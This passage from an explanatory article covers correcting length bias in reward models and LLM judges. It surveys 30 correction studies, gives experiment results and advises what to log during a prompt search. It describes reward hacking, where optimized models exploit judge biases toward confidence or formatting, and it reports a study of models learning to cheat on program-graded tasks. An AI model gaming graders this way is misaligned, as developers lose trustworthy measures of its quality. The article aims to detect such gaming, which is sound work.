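A second theorem states that two measurements are sufficient to identify which of the four outcomes occurred. If the developer optimizes once against the original score and once against the corrected one, the measurements are the change in the outputs' true quality and the change in every other feature that shouldn't matter. The theorem is close to true by definition, since these measurements define the outcomes, but it is useful for showing what to measure. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena score a model's own outputs but report only an overall result, so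 they can't show whether an improvement came with a rise in confidence.

True quality is still hard to measure, and a developer who could measure it easily wouldn't need a judge. A substitute measure can fail to show the damage, as MMLU did in the training experiment.

When quality falls, Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying only part of the correction, such as a quarter, half or three quarters. If any partial correction beats the original score, the full one was too large. If none does, the correction is probably removing something useful, such as detail that readers needed, and changing its size will not fix that.

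Corrections can also change the scale of the scores. Halving every reward leaves all rankings the same, but in training it has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the model changes less. A developer could mistake this smaller change for a reduction in bias. Reporting the standard deviation of scores before and after the correction would show the change in scale. Rescaling does not affect a prompt search that keeps the highest score.

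### A survey of 30 corrections

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this evidence in 30 published works on correcting reward biases, most of them about length. They found none that reported enough to certify a successful correction.

| Evidence on optimized outputs | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but other features went largely unmeasured | 12 |
| The correction's effect on quality was not measured or not isolated | 13 |

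The first group includes balancing training data for length. In *A Long Way to Go*, models trained with balanced RLCD data won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. When Bu and colleagues balanced WebGPT's data, their model won 25% of its comparisons and lost 45%. Calibration and the activation method also belong in this group, but only because of the re-test.

*ODIN* and several other methods that retrain the reward model are in the second group. Their better results on optimized outputs count in their favour, and "not certified" is a much weaker verdict than "failed". But *ODIN*'s results have been hard to reproduce. In Bu and colleagues' version, the corrected model won 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected one and lost 31%, although its answers were about a fifth shorter.

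The survey's standard is very strict. As Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can measure every irrelevant feature, so a study can show at most that no substitution occurred among the features it tracked. Their method also compares averages, so it would miss a correction that made half the answers overconfident and the other half underconfident. The more useful finding is that none of the surveyed works measured confidence in optimized outputs, even though a length penalty could easily affect it.

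### Other experiments with continued optimization

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) provides independent evidence that removing a measured length bias doesn't make a score safe to optimize. The reward is a single score that a frozen critic model gives each attempt at a problem. The critic favoured short answers. Among answers to the same problem that were all correct or all incorrect, its score had a −0.43 correlation with length. The researchers corrected for this bias at four strengths and trained a model on each version.

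| Strength of correction | Change in answer length |
|---|---|
| None | −35.2% |
| Weak | −4.2% |
| Stronger | +12.8% |
| Full | +33.6% |

Training shortened the answers with no correction and lengthened them by almost as much with the full correction. Accuracy on new problems peaked and then declined in all four runs. The run in which length hardly changed is the most informative, because a developer watching only length would have considered it a success.

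The relation between length and correctness can also change during training. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tested length penalties of three sizes on models that reason step by step. Early in training, shorter answers were more often correct, so the penalty also favored accuracy. That correlation weakened as training continued. Larger penalties shortened answers faster but lowered accuracy more for the same reduction in length. A penalty rate that works early in training may therefore be too high later.

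Other corrections have held up better. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) introduces group relative reward rescaling. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO increased the average Arena-Hard-Auto answer from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the new method, the average was 1,178 tokens, while the score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Answers grew longer early in training, then shortened once the score had stabilized. This is strong evidence that training can raise a judge's score without adding length. But the score comes from a language-model judge, so part of the gain may have come from the answers' confidence or formatting.

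A plain length penalty can also stop answers from growing too quickly. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), final answers grew rapidly during training without a penalty, while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. With a penalty, both grew at a moderate rate.

Length corrections are more reliable when training can check whether an answer is right. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared rewarding brevity in all answers with rewarding it only in correct ones. Rewarding it only in correct answers led to shorter answers and higher accuracy. When short wrong answers were also rewarded, they scored about as well as long correct ones, which weakened the incentive to shorten the correct ones.

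*Countdown-Code* (2026) studies a different kind of exploitation, in which models learn to cheat on tasks that a program grades. A fixed penalty for each detected case of cheating let true performance recover and keep improving throughout training. A larger penalty also reduced cheating on other programming tests, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on another. But the method needs a way to detect cheating during training. Blog posts and advice usually have no such check, so the developer has to look for side effects in the outputs.

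### What to log during a prompt search

Lamparth and colleagues wrote their recommendations for people who develop reward models, but most of them carry over to a prompt search. Before it starts, the developer sets aside about 200 questions with known answers, similar to those the finished prompt will face, and keeps them out of the optimizer's reach. After each round, the current best prompt answers all of them, and the developer records:

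- **Length.** The average number of words, and the correlation between length and corrected score among answers to the same question.
- **Formatting.** The number of headers, list items, bold phrases and emojis per answer.
- **Confidence.** The average probability that the model assigns to its answer, or the share of answers that express any doubt.
- **Correctness.** The share of right answers, checked by a program or by a different judge with a reference answer.

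The correlation requires several answers per question, which the round's competing prompts can supply. An invented log shows what the other measurements can reveal:

| Round | Corrected score | Words | Formatting marks | Stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 220 | 2 | 0.78 | 61% |
| 3 | 6.9 | 224 | 2 | 0.79 | 64% |
| 6 | 7.4 | 218 | 6 | 0.84 | 60% |
| 9 | 7.8 | 215 | 9 | 0.91 | 49% |

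After round 3, the answers become more heavily formatted and more confident, and by round 9 far fewer are correct. The correction still appears to be working because the score rises in every round and length stays flat. The developer should go back to the prompt from round 3 and find out what the judge is rewarding.

With 200 questions and an accuracy near 60%, each figure in such a log has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the drop from 64% to 60% could be chance, but the drop to 49% probably isn't. Using the same questions every round makes the comparisons more precise. Testing ten rounds requires 2,000 extra answers, or fewer if the developer tests only every third round.

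The log shows that something went wrong, but not whether the length correction caused it. To find out, the developer can run the same search with the uncorrected score and compare the two logs. If confidence rises equally in both, the judge's existing bias towards confidence was enough to drive the search. If it rises only with the correction, the search probably substituted confidence for length. It is also worth repeating the search with a second model carrying out the prompts, because the theorem shows that the same correction can help one model and harm another.

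The correctness figures must not be part of the optimizer's score, or the search will start to fit those 200 questions. Choosing round 3 for its accuracy already uses the questions once, so the final prompt needs one more test on questions that weren't used to choose it.
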